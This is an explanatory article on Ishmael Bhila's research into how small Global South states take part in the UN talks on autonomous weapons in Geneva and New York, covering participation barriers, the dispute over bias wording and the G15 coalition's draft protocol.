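# Ishmael Bhila on Global South Coalitions and the UN General Assembly Resolutions on Autonomous Weapons

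## Who Ishmael Bhila is and how the two UN forums work

Ishmael Bhila is a researcher at Paderborn University in Germany who studies how small states from the Global South take part in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. States have held these talks in Geneva since 2014, under a weapons treaty whose members decide by consensus. Since 2023 the UN General Assembly in New York, which decides by vote, has also passed resolutions on the subject. Bhila mainly argues that the Geneva talks shut out many of the states with the most to fear from these weapons, and that some of those states responded by forming coalitions.

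An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Strained missions* (Bhila, 2024) takes this definition from a proposal that the State of Palestine submitted in Geneva in 2023. Governments had not agreed on a definition by 2024, when the Secretary-General summarised their views in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2024). UN documents usually put "lethal" in front of the term, but several states wanted to drop the word because a weapon's lethality depends on how it is used. Several also wanted to exempt certain anti-aircraft and missile defences, which armies have used for decades, and states disagreed on whether the definition should include artificial intelligence.

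Bhila's usage is looser than the definition. In *Strained missions* he also counts software that helps commanders decide and automated systems that a human operates, because these affect the security of small states. He gives Israel's use of AI in Gaza as an example of what such states face. A program that proposes targets to an officer falls outside the strict definition, so the Gaza example is a better argument for worrying about military AI in general than for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The reported attack in Libya is closer to the definition but less certain. In a 2023 interview with the Research Society of International Law (RSIL) in Pakistan, Bhila said without qualification that Libya was the first country to suffer an attack by such a weapon, the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone. A year later, in *Strained missions*, he wrote only that the first recorded use "is believed" to have happened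 there in 2020.

### Career and writings

Bhila's staff profile at the University of Siegen, *Bhila, Ishmael, M.Sc*, lists a sociology degree from Great Zimbabwe University (2016), a certificate in development studies from Portsmouth in Britain (2017) and a master's in international relations from Midlands State University in Zimbabwe (2022). He began his doctoral research in international law at Portsmouth and moved to Germany in 2024. According to Paderborn University, he has been a research associate there since October of that year. In 2024 and 2025 he also held a fellowship at Siegen's research centre "Media of Cooperation", which helped fund his work. His contributor's biography from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Ishmael Bhila*, describes his method as event ethnography, which means he sits in on the negotiations and records who speaks, for how long and about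 what.

Bhila has also taken part, as a campaigner, in the process he studies. He belongs to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations that seeks a new treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons, according to its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*. Since 2017 he has directed Virtual Planet Africa, a member organisation that tries to bring more African states into the talks. When the Secretary-General collected views in 2024, Virtual Planet Africa filed a joint submission with two other groups, and the University of Siegen names Bhila as one of the submission's three writers.

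A Heinrich Böll Foundation video, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and the Global Majority*, openly describes him as both a researcher and a campaigner. But in the closing declaration of *Strained missions*, he reports no conflict of interest and discloses the Siegen funding without mentioning the campaign. This does little to weaken his counts of who attended and who spoke, since anyone can check them against UN records. His membership matters more where he attributes motives to the large military powers or judges how much the coalitions achieved. He does not always agree with fellow campaigners, however. In the RSIL interview, he said that civil society had largely failed to stigmatise the weapons, and that production had gone so far that a complete ban was now "an exercise in futility".

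His writing on the talks themselves consists mainly of that interview and *Strained missions*. In the interview he attributes the small number of African delegations at the Geneva talks to more urgent crises at home, tiny diplomatic missions and a treaty that half the continent has not joined. *Strained missions* extends the argument to small states in other regions. He argues that their diplomats must master a technical subject with little help from their governments and under pressure from great powers, but that some have still changed the discussion by pooling their expertise.

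Two other texts from 2024 concern algorithmic bias, the tendency of software to treat some groups of people worse than others. The longer one is "Putting algorithmic bias on top of the agenda", an article in the journal *Digital War* that the University of Siegen lists among Bhila's publications. In it he argues that ingrained bias is a more serious problem than most of the risks discussed in Geneva, because developers take longer to repair a discriminatory algorithm than a government takes to apologise for an occasional mistake. Much of his evidence comes from civilian software, such as face recognition and machine translation, and its relevance to weapons is an inference.

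The shorter text is a blog post Bhila wrote with Ingvild Bode, a professor at the University of Southern Denmark. In *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, Bode and Bhila (2024) distinguish social bias already in the data, bias added by technical design, and bias that emerges when particular people use the system. They trace all three from the data set through design and use to later review. In one example, a system keeps flagging people of a certain appearance from one neighbourhood and treats its own earlier output as confirmation. The post is about software that advises human decision-makers, so it bears on autonomous weapons only indirectly.

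Bhila's *Investigating the kill cloud* (2025) looks at networked warfare more widely. "Kill cloud" means the web of sensors, data and software that is replacing the older "kill chain", in which people analysed the data and made the decisions. Bhila ties the secrecy around such systems to impunity for war crimes, in a passage that IMI, a German research group on militarisation, reprinted in *Kill Cloud* (2025). Bhila's piece is a commentary on a conference held in Berlin in late 2024, which the Disruption Network Lab organised with a research network that Paderborn University leads. Bhila had worked for that research network the same year, so he writes about the conference as an insider.

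Bhila returns to governance in his newest article, *Decentring the governance of AI in the military* (Bhila, 2026). He criticises scholars for treating people in formerly colonised countries as victims or overlooking them, and describes their part in making norms for military AI.

### How Geneva and New York decide

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty banning or restricting weapons that cause excessive injury or harm civilians indiscriminately. Bhila counted 126 member states in 2023, compared with 193 in the UN. States that have not joined may attend as observers, as Singapore did before it began the process of joining.

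The convention's articles are mostly general, and its rules on particular weapons are in attached protocols. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. In 1995, the members adopted a protocol on blinding laser weapons before such lasers were widely used, and Bhila told RSIL that states should follow that precedent and act early on autonomous weapons.

Since 2017 the formal discussions have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts. Its participants are government delegations, not the independent specialists its name suggests, and every CCW member may send one. They meet for a week or more, usually twice a year, to debate one another's papers and negotiate a report. The group cannot adopt a protocol. It reports to the CCW's members, who renew its mandate and would have to decide whether to open treaty negotiations. According to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*,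 a bulletin from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, delegations in March 2026 were working through a draft text for a possible instrument as the last session of the group's three-year mandate approached.

All these bodies follow the consensus rule, under which a decision passes only if no member objects. A state that dislikes a text can still let it through by staying silent. A government can also block a new protocol for everyone, even though it could decline to join it.

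Still, there is a serious case for the rule. The convention stresses that all states should join, "especially the militarily significant states", and a protocol written without the makers of autonomous weapons might restrain very few of them.

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly. Draft resolutions on weapons go first to the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, to which every member also belongs. The committee debates and votes on the drafts each autumn, and those that pass go to the full Assembly for a second vote, usually in December. Most resolutions need only a simple majority of the states voting yes or no, though the Assembly can require two thirds on important questions. No state has a veto. Palestine is a full member of the CCW and can block consensus in Geneva, but it has no vote in New York because it is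 an observer state at the UN.

The Assembly is open, but its resolutions on weapons are recommendations and do not legally bind states. It can, however, start a process that ends in a treaty, or adopt a treaty text and open it for signature. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. States that sign and ratify such a treaty are bound by it, just as they are by a CCW protocol. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also began with an Assembly vote, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

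Bhila criticizes the Geneva talks, but he also has reservations about New York. In *Strained missions* he grants that voting demands little of small states, but he calls it more political than technical and complains that states vote on texts they contributed nothing to. Consensus forces delegations to understand the substance, and he thinks its results work better. In his view, though, a small mission can hardly manage that much work.

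Parts of this comparison are oversimplified. Any member of the Assembly can sponsor a draft or propose amendments before the vote, and Bhila mentions that the First Committee handles about 70 resolutions a session, which is also a burden. When comparing the forums, he gives no example of a consensus text that worked better than a voted one. The nuclear ban treaty would support his case, and the Arms Trade Treaty would complicate it.

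### Small states, postcolonial theory and the "Global South"

Bhila does not measure a small state by its population or territory. He means a state with little power relative to others, and in *Strained missions* he gives six marks of one:

- it is less militarised than Western states;
- no regional military alliance such as NATO protects it;
- its economy is vulnerable;
- the international system has historically marginalised it;
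- it has limited capability to influence foreign policy;
- its internal politics are fragile.

Every state he includes shows at least three of the six. The states on the other side are those he calls highly militarised, such as the United States and Russia.

A relative definition suits the subject, since what matters in a weapons negotiation is how much a delegation can do compared with the others. But the definition is easy to meet, and Bhila sets no thresholds for any of the six marks. One of the countries whose diplomats he interviewed has about 45 million people. His examples of small states include Malta, which belongs to the European Union. His list of small-state delegations with a strong reputation includes Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, although he elsewhere contrasts small states with nuclear powers. It is therefore worth checking which states he means when he makes a claim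 about what "small states" want or have achieved.

He approaches these states through postcolonial theory, which studies how inequalities from the colonial period survive in institutions that formally treat everyone as equal. Many of today's members were still colonies when the UN was founded, so they joined an order that others had designed. A postcolonial scholar asks who wrote the rules, whose knowledge counts as expertise and which concerns are left out of the final text. Bhila also wants to show how excluded people respond, so he gives the diplomats' strategies as much attention as their difficulties. He concedes that conflicts within the Global South weaken its moral arguments on disarmament.

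The approach draws attention to things a study of great-power rivalry would miss. It also assumes that the system is unequal for historical reasons, an assumption that interviews with diplomats cannot easily test. A delegate may have to cover five subjects alone because of a colonial legacy, a small budget, or a government with other priorities. Bhila reports all three, and his theory gives most weight to the first.

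"Global South" is a loose label for the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, most of them poorer than Europe and North America and many of them former colonies. Bhila told RSIL in 2023 that the term was "almost useless" for analysing who takes part in these talks and how they differ. He included Russia, China and India in it, though many writers would not count Russia, and in his view all three side in one way or another with the United States and Britain against serious regulation. He objected to scholars using the term for everyone who is not Western, but he did not want to abolish it, and he liked "Third World" even less. He did think that states as different as Türkiye, Cuba, India and Palestine share a demand that nobody impose rules on them and that sovereign equality be real.

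A year later, the title of *Strained missions* narrowed the term to "small states from the Global South", which excludes China, India and Russia, the large powers that had made the broader term useless to him. He returns to the broad sense when he counts the Global South states outside the CCW, but this doesn't change the count, because all three belong to the convention.

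## Why small states struggle to be heard in Geneva

Bhila bases his account of the Geneva talks on two of his 2024 articles, *Strained missions* and the longer of the two texts on algorithmic bias.

For *Strained missions*, Bhila interviewed ten diplomats in Geneva between May and December 2023. Four represented African states, three Asian states, two Latin American states and one a Middle Eastern state. Each was the only person at their mission who handled disarmament. Bhila promised them anonymity and does not name their countries. He also observed sessions of the Group of Governmental Experts from 2022 onwards, in person or online, and went through recordings back to 2017. He then sorted his notes and the interviews by theme.

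To study bias, he read 73 working papers and other submissions from 2017 to 2023, along with states' statements and the chairs' reports. He tracked when a state raised bias, how others reacted and whether the point reached the final report. He considered only weapons that target people.

Ten interviews are enough to show that a problem exists and how it works, especially since all ten diplomats brought up the size of their delegation. But Bhila doesn't explain how he chose them. Since they all worked at missions in Geneva, the sample leaves out states with no mission there, which are probably worse off. It also leaves out small, rich European countries. Some of their diplomats may also handle disarmament by themselves, so without them it is hard to tell how much of the strain comes from being in the Global South and how much from having a small foreign ministry. Ten interviews also can't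 establish how many states face each barrier or which barrier matters most.

The documents are easier to check because the UN publishes them, but delegations do much of their bargaining in informal meetings that leave no public record. Bhila also writes that almost none of the submissions from highly militarised states mention racial, ethnic or gender bias, but he gives no count.

### From joining the treaty to speaking in the room

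A state must belong to the CCW to have a say in Geneva, and Bhila's membership figures vary. In 2023 he told RSIL that 126 states were parties and that four more had signed without ratifying. In the study of bias he includes the four signatories in the 126 and counts 65 UN members outside the treaty. In *Strained missions* he counts 63 states outside it from the Global South alone.

The version he gave RSIL fits the other numbers best. The Holy See and Palestine belong to the CCW but are not UN members, so 124 UN members had joined it, four had only signed it and 65 had done neither. Andorra is the only European state he finds among the 65. If he excluded both Andorra and Singapore, which was joining at the time, he would get 63.

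The membership has since grown slightly. On 3 September 2026 the chair of the talks told delegates "we are 128", according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The Dutch foreign minister gave the same number two days later, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Of the 193 UN members, 67 are still outside, including any that have signed but not ratified.

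The gaps are widest in Africa and the Caribbean. By Bhila's count, 26 of Africa's 54 states had joined or signed by 2023. He counts five members among 24 Caribbean states, though he must be including territories, since the region has only about half that many independent countries.

Treaty membership explains only some of the silence. Bhila told RSIL that 17 African states had contributed to the talks at least once since 2017. If all 17 were among the 26 with a tie to the treaty, about two thirds of that group had spoken at some point. Few of them kept coming. At the session of 15–19 May 2023, Bhila saw delegates from five African states: Algeria, Cameroon, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and South Africa. Only Algeria (on the Monday) and South Africa (on the Friday) spoke, both very briefly.

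That session may have been a low point. A draft of the *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (GGE on LAWS, 2023), dated 6 May, provisionally lists 73 participating members, eight of them African. Since the draft predates the May session, the list presumably reflects attendance in March. It includes Burkina Faso, Djibouti and Madagascar, none of which Bhila saw in May. Either fewer African delegations came in May, or some had registered without taking their seats.

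Bhila attributes the absences mainly to money, writing that most small states cannot afford to send people. The CCW has a sponsorship programme meant to widen participation, but he does not examine whether it helps. He also tells RSIL that few African governments want autonomous weapons, so the subject is "almost a non-issue" to them, while the three he thinks might want them (Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa) have taken part from the start. This second explanation is hard to reconcile with the language of exclusion. Singapore saw no merit in joining at first but later changed its mind, which Bhila suggests may be because of its AI industry. Some states therefore stay away by choice, though with more diplomats they would not have to choose which talks to attend.

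### One diplomat, many subjects

Zimbabwe had 12 people at its Geneva mission in 2023, and Bhila estimates that such a mission has about 560 UN treaties to follow. For each session on autonomous weapons, a diplomat has to study earlier reports, review every provision in other states' proposals, prepare statements and respond to changes on the spot, often while another meeting is taking place. One interviewee told Bhila that a delegate from a weapons-producing country had asked which paragraph of the report the interviewee was responsible for. The delegate assumed that every country divided the report among several experts, but the interviewee had to cover all of it. Missions also rotate their staff, so a successor may have to learn the subject from the beginning. Bhila told RSIL that in 2023 the draft report was available only in English, although by his count more than half of Africa's states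 are French-speaking.

Small states usually choose a few issues to focus on. One diplomat gave the example of Barbados, which would concentrate on climate change, where it is very influential, and not appear in other talks. In three of the interviews, diplomats described their priorities, such as debt, terrorism and underdevelopment, as "bread and butter" issues. Another diplomat said that their country's disarmament work was about nuclear weapons and that even thinking about autonomous ones was "far-fetched".

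Diplomats who do take up the subject often get little help from home. The United States, China and the larger European countries have policies on AI or autonomous weapons that their delegates can defend, but many small states have none. Their diplomats must master the subject before persuading the ministry that it deserves attention, and then get approval for each position while the text is still changing. One interviewee said that large delegations might bring eight experts, while a capital 12 or 14 hours away by plane could not send even one. Acting without approval is risky. Bhila describes an African diplomat who raised gender inequality in disarmament and was sternly warned by the capital for introducing ideas that nobody there had discussed. That happened in New York, so the problem isn't limited to Geneva or caused only by the consensus rule.

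A small delegation can still be influential. Palestine's consisted of one woman, and another diplomat told Bhila that the Americans took her seriously because of her arguments and her working paper. Costa Rica and Panama, which have no armies and rely on international law for their security, have also been among the most active states. They already had a reason to care about the subject before the talks began, which may matter as much as staff numbers.

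The last barrier is dependence on stronger states. Some interviewees said that small developing countries keep quiet about certain issues in these talks in return for support on trade and development. This is Bhila's most serious finding, since more staff or training would not fix it, but it is also one of the hardest to verify. He names no bargain, and a government would have good reason to hide one. A diplomat also told him during a session that "we are waiting to see what our partners think about the issue." Bhila takes this to mean that the country was waiting for China and Russia, which goes further than his evidence. He may well know that from context, but waiting for allies is also ordinary diplomacy, and European Union members do it too.

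### The dispute over bias

Bhila's main example of a concern that disappeared comes from a paragraph that delegations discussed in May 2023. It listed ways to keep a weapon from attacking the wrong target. In the draft of 6 May, the GGE on LAWS proposed measures to "reduce automation bias in system operators" (their tendency to trust a machine too readily) and to "reduce unintended bias in artificial intelligence capabilities".

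On 17 May the Philippines asked for a clearer reference to racial and gender bias. Canada wanted the paragraph to mention ethnicity, gender, age and disability. Costa Rica, Panama and Mexico made the same point, and Mexico added that states should prevent bias, not just mitigate it. The next day's draft, Bhila told RSIL, contained the words "inter alia, ethnicity, gender" but not race. The final report mentioned none of these. Its wording on bias, as Bhila quotes it, matches the draft from before the session.

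Bhila overstates the loss when he tells RSIL that the final draft "removed the concerns altogether". The report still described bias as a technical fault, but it no longer mentioned the people whom bias might harm.

The wording that survived was nearly identical to phrases that the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea had put forward in a set of draft articles that spring. This supports Bhila's view that the report followed the priorities of highly militarised states. But the two sides did not divide neatly into North and South, since Canada co-sponsored those draft articles and then asked for the longer list.

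Bhila's evidence suggests that a list of groups is worth fighting over. He cites a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that face-analysis software misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A developer who checks only the average error rate could miss a gap like that, but would know where to look if the rule named race and gender. The word "unintended" is also a problem, because it doesn't cover a military that deliberately uses ethnicity to pick targets. A general phrase does cover groups that a list might omit, and it is easier for 126 states to accept. But a government that accepts the general phrase and refuses the list may want to avoid the tests the list would require.

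Something similar had happened in 2019, according to the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta, whom Bhila quotes. An early version of that year's report included a paragraph warning that autonomous weapons could worsen racial and gender discrimination. No state objected to it in the discussion, Chengeta writes, but it was missing from the version that delegations received that evening. South Africa and Canada asked why, but the paragraph was not restored. The 2019 report did list possible bias in data sets as a matter needing clarification, so in both years the text kept the technical problem but omitted discrimination. Chengeta's account does not establish who asked for the deletion, and the chair may have made it to avoid an objection that nobody had yet voiced.

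From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its new chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. In *The issue of bias*, a paper for the youth organisation Encode Justice, Colijn and Podar (2024) complained that the September 2024 version dealt only with unwanted bias in data sets and automation bias. The passage on bias in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 2025, still did not mention race or gender. Acheson (2026) reported in January, in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, that states were now to "prevent and mitigate" bias instead of reducing it. Mexico had asked for prevention in 2023, so it got part of what it wanted. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots criticised the passage in *Box IV* (2026), a statement to delegates in March 2026, and named racism, sexism and ableism.

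Delegations discussed two paragraphs on bias on 3 September 2026, in the last week of negotiations. According to the United Nations transcript, none of the delegations that commented on them asked for them to mention race or gender. Peru had earlier supported the provisions on bias. The delegations argued over the words "as feasible" in the chair's latest draft, which called on states to prevent and mitigate bias "as feasible". Britain and Switzerland worried that this gave states too much room, and Belgium and Norway also preferred the older wording, "as far as possible". The United States wanted neither phrase, and the chair dropped the qualifier. The United States also wanted a closer link between these measures and compliance with international humanitarian law, the law governing the conduct of war.

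The text that states adopted about a day and a half later probably kept both paragraphs in some form. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegations to preserve the references to bias. Its later report, *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), listed what delegations had cut, including ethical considerations and the requirements that a weapon be predictable and traceable, but the list did not include bias. If both paragraphs survived, the agreed language is firmer than in 2023 but still describes bias as a technical fault, and in the draft it was a recommendation ("should"), not an obligation.

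### Do powerful states run out the clock?

Bhila told RSIL in 2023 that highly militarised states often made sure that discussions ran into the night. Small delegations, which could not send in a fresh team, would then leave, and concerns like these would drop out of the discussion.

Negotiations in Geneva have run late into the night. In May 2023 the meeting went on until 1am, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road*. *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella, 2024) reports that Austria later recalled making compromises "in a room deprived of oxygen, very late, under time pressure". In 2026 the chair scheduled informal talks for the Thursday evening. On the Friday he "stopped the clock", which allowed the meeting to continue past its deadline without formally missing it, and called everyone back for 7.30pm, according to a United Nations transcript.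 The meeting finished early on Saturday.

Such nights are probably also harder on a delegation of one, because a diplomat who has read the whole report alone all week has no one to take over at midnight, while a team of lawyers can take turns. But neither Bhila nor the campaign groups counted who was in the room at different hours, so even this is an inference, though a reasonable one.

Bhila told RSIL that his research showed states deliberately prolong sessions to disadvantage small delegations, but he gave no example of a state doing so. He said this a month after the May session, when he had barely begun his interviews, and he does not repeat the claim in *Strained missions*, the study based on those interviews. The consensus rule is also a simpler explanation for why sessions run late. Any state can hold out until the last moment, and the pressure to compromise is greatest just before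 the deadline, so talks would tend to end late even if every delegation were the same size.

The timing of the 2023 dispute doesn't fit the claim well either. The draft that appeared the day after the Philippines spoke, before the final night, already omitted race. The late session could explain only why the remaining words on ethnicity and gender were also removed.

The best evidence of deliberate tactics concerns conduct other than exhausting small delegations. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) describes how Russia insisted that observers leave the room on the last day of the May 2023 talks. The chair agreed. Those he sent out included campaigners, international organisations and observer states, so countries that had not joined the CCW could no longer listen. Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, argues that Russia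 and the United States were stalling by different means to give their arms industries time. States could delay a treaty for that reason without trying to exhaust small delegations.

Austria came closer to Bhila's charge after the 2026 session. It complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute to a text three years in the making, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But some of the states that lost out were well staffed. On the Thursday, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Switzerland had defended the requirement of predictability alongside Pakistan, Panama and Peru, while the United States and Israel wanted to delete it, and by Saturday it was gone. A larger delegation would not have saved it, because its opponents could block the whole report.

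Small states can also miss a decision while their delegates are still at the talks. In August 2024 the chair presented a fourth version of the definition of an autonomous weapon on a Friday afternoon. Panama and Costa Rica, which were present and had taken an active part in the talks, objected that the chair had held consultations on the new text without them. Panama added that some of the wording had never come up in the open meeting.

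## How the coalitions formed and what they proposed

A diplomat who covers a subject alone can share the work with colleagues from other countries. Developing countries already had groups for this at the UN, chiefly the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement, which began among states that refused to take sides in the Cold War. In *Strained missions*, Bhila argues that these blocs have become "mere ideological spaces where political solidarity is pledged". He grants that they may have served small states well in the past, but he thinks they contribute little of the technical knowledge needed to draft a treaty.

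One of Bhila's interviewees explained that whichever state chairs a bloc takes the previous statement and changes "a few things to match the current situation". Another said that the members had no common position on disarmament. That is easy to believe, since the Non-Aligned Movement includes India, a persistent opponent of a new treaty. A third complained that delegations learn little through a bloc about what other countries want and fear, which negotiators need to know.

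Bhila sees more promise in small, semi-formal groups of states that already share a goal and have diplomats who know the subject. His example is the Group of 15 (G15), which drafts joint proposals in the CCW.

### From three states to fifteen

Bhila dates the group to 2020, when Costa Rica, Panama and the Philippines began to present common positions in favour of a legally binding instrument. In his account, Peru, El Salvador and Uruguay joined next, followed by Palestine, Ecuador, Sierra Leone and Argentina. These ten states submitted a working paper in 2021 as the G10. Kazakhstan, Guatemala, Nigeria, Colombia and the Dominican Republic had joined by January 2024, bringing the number to fifteen.

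Laura Bruun gives a different account from Bhila's in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. She writes that the group began in 2021 with six states, including Sierra Leone but not El Salvador. The documents support her on the order in which states joined. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a joint commentary from that spring by Costa Rica, Panama, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. *Areas of Alignment* (2021), from Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, adds Peru to the sponsors of the June paper. Bhila may still be right that three of the states were coordinating a year earlier, but the group included an African state from its first joint papers.

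UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists Colombia as a co-sponsor of the group's 2023 paper. By the CCW's annual meeting that year, Reaching Critical Will was using the name "G15".

| When | Name | States that joined |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Group of 6 | Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, Philippines, Sierra Leone, Uruguay |
| September 2021 | G10 | Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador, Palestine |
| Early December 2021 | G11 | Nigeria |
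| End of 2021 | G13 | Guatemala, Kazakhstan |
| 2023 | G15 | Colombia, Dominican Republic |

The group's members did not all sign every document. Palestine and Peru did not sponsor its 2022 draft treaty. The United Nations report on the views the Secretary-General collected in 2024 lists a joint submission from thirteen of the fifteen members together with Chile, and a separate one from Argentina. This flexibility is useful because a member that dislikes a paper can leave its name off without stopping the others. That is not possible in the talks themselves, where decisions require consensus.

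Members also took turns speaking for the group, which saves a good deal of work for a mission with one disarmament diplomat. According to Bruun's notes, Palestine spoke for the group in September 2021, and the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Peru did so on different subjects in December.

### From principles to a draft treaty

In June 2021 the six founders recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, a recommendation Stop Killer Robots (2021) welcomed. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that by the autumn the G10 wanted a new CCW protocol prohibiting fully autonomous weapons and antipersonnel ones. According to Bhila, the G10's working paper also asked delegations to consider human rights law and international criminal law, as well as international humanitarian law.

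Delegations agreed to little of this. Bruun writes that Russia and the United States thought it premature to include bias in the recommendations. Most delegations wanted the term "human control", but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those opposed. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland doubted that limits on targeting people were legally feasible.

The next year, ten members submitted a *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2022). They proposed to list the points delegations already agreed on, develop them in the group's report and then ask the CCW's members for a mandate to negotiate. Eleven members also wrote a treaty text, *Draft Protocol VI* (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2022), so called because the convention already had five protocols.

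Its central term is "meaningful human control", which the sponsors used to mean that a person exercises judgement over the use of the weapon and can supervise it, step in and abort the operation. States would have to keep such control throughout the life cycle of any weapon with autonomous functions. They would also have to ensure that weapons don't rely on data that can amplify social bias, "including gender and racial bias". Delegations tried and failed to get this kind of language into the 2023 report. Other articles would require states to register and track autonomous weapons, review new ones for legality, guard against theft by terrorists and report on their compliance every year.

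In 2021 the group had wanted a ban on weapons that target people, but the draft does not include one. The sponsors may have left it out to make the text easier to accept in a forum where any state could block it.

### Is human control valuable in itself?

Bhila thinks the group's main contribution was to change what delegations debated, which had mostly been whether existing international humanitarian law was sufficient. That law requires distinction (attacking only military targets), proportionality (not causing civilian harm excessive for the military gain) and precaution (taking feasible steps to spare civilians). If human control matters only because it helps armies follow these rules, an army could give it up once a machine followed them better than soldiers do.

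According to Bhila, the G15 rejects that conclusion. Its members hold that human control is "an intrinsic value", so a machine should not decide whom to attack even when the attack would be lawful. The United States has argued nearly the opposite. According to Bruun, it told delegations in 2021 that autonomous weapons could sometimes improve ethical standards because they might be more accurate.

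The group's papers are less consistent than Bhila's summary. In the roadmap, the sponsors call human judgement and control essential "in order to ensure" compliance with international law, which makes control a means to compliance. Elsewhere in the roadmap, they raise concerns about the loss of human dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility that would remain even if a machine never broke the law.

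The draft protocol has a more awkward problem in the clause meant to put the group's main principle into law. The clause prohibits a weapon if its designers mean it to attack outside meaningful human control "and" its use violates humanitarian law or the dictates of public conscience. Taken literally, this would exempt a weapon that nobody controlled but that met those other standards. The wording is probably a slip. The Philippines described the two conditions as separate grounds for a ban in a press release, *Philippines, like-minded states propose draft treaty on autonomous weapon systems* (Philippine Mission to the UN in Geneva, 2022), and the general duty to retain human control would cover such a weapon anyway.

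### The rival draft articles

Bhila claims that with this text the G15 "obliged the big powers to start drafting their contributions as 'Draft Articles'", that is, as legal provisions instead of discussion papers. His evidence is an interview on 25 September 2023, in which a diplomat called the articles "the American way of extending their hand".

The order of events fits Bhila's claim. The group submitted its protocol in the last week of July 2022. The other text, *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2023), is dated 13 March 2023 and came from the United States and five of its allies. But *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere* (Moyes and Sohrabi, 2023) describes what these states brought to the March session as a revised version of their joint document. So Bhila's claim mainly has to explain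 the change of format.

That also has a simpler explanation. The mandate for the 2022 and 2023 talks was to consider possible measures, "taking into account the example of existing protocols". The CCW's members had already asked for something like treaty language, so both sides had reason to supply it.

Three limits on design are almost the same in the group's roadmap and in the draft articles. Both rule out weapons designed to attack or terrorise civilians, weapons that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm, and weapons whose attacks would not be a commander's responsibility. The Americans and their allies could have borrowed these limits from the roadmap, but the similar wording doesn't settle the matter either. The roadmap collected points that its sponsors considered common ground, and they may have taken these limits from somebody else's earlier proposal.

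The six states conceded little in substance. They never mention meaningful human control in their seven articles, and they suggest that commanders may sometimes need to consider using an autonomous weapon as a precaution to protect civilians. Under the last article, the text creates no legal obligation. Its sponsors presented the treaty-like text as a clarification of existing law.

A diplomat interviewed that day also told Bhila that the middle position of Brazil, Chile and Mexico was heading towards voluntary measures, and speculated that the three countries might have autonomous weapons themselves. This judgement is doubtful, since Bruun's notes show that in 2021 the three proposed elements for a framework "conducive to a legally binding instrument". The diplomat may have been thinking of earlier years. Even so, a single interview is weak evidence for a claim about why the United States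 changed the format of a paper.

The group's influence is also hard to separate from that of its allies. Twelve of its thirteen members at the time joined eleven other states, including Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, in a CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2022) working paper. Costa Rica and Panama later wrote a paper on bias with Canada, Germany, Ireland and Mexico (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). The interviewee who spoke of the outstretched hand also saw "a more ethical flavour" in the group's reports, but Austria and the ICRC had also pressed the ethical case. By September 2026, delegations had cut the ethical considerations from the agreed text.

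The dates are consistent with a weaker version of Bhila's claim. The group gave delegations a complete treaty text before the United States and its partners produced their articles, which made it harder to argue that it was too early for legal drafting. This was an achievement for eleven mostly small delegations, but it did not force other states to act.

### Four regional conferences

While the G15 worked inside the CCW, some of its members also raised autonomous weapons in their own regions, where states could take part without belonging to the convention.

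Costa Rica and FUNPADEM, a local non-governmental organisation, held the first such conference on 23–24 February 2023. Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch describe it in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*. Nearly every government in Latin America and the Caribbean attended, and 13 other countries, including Russia and the United States, sent observers. The participants adopted the Belén Communiqué, agreeing to work together for the "urgent negotiation" of a legally binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. They referred to "other multilateral fora" besides the CCW but did not choose a forum. Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago were open to using the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council.

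Thirty-three states supported the communiqué, according to Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023). They included Caribbean states that had no representation in the CCW. By the time Costa Rica gave a statement to the CCW's annual meeting later in 2023, 36 states had signed the communiqué, a similar Ibero-American text, or both, according to Reaching Critical Will. Costa Rica spoke only for those that belonged to the CCW.

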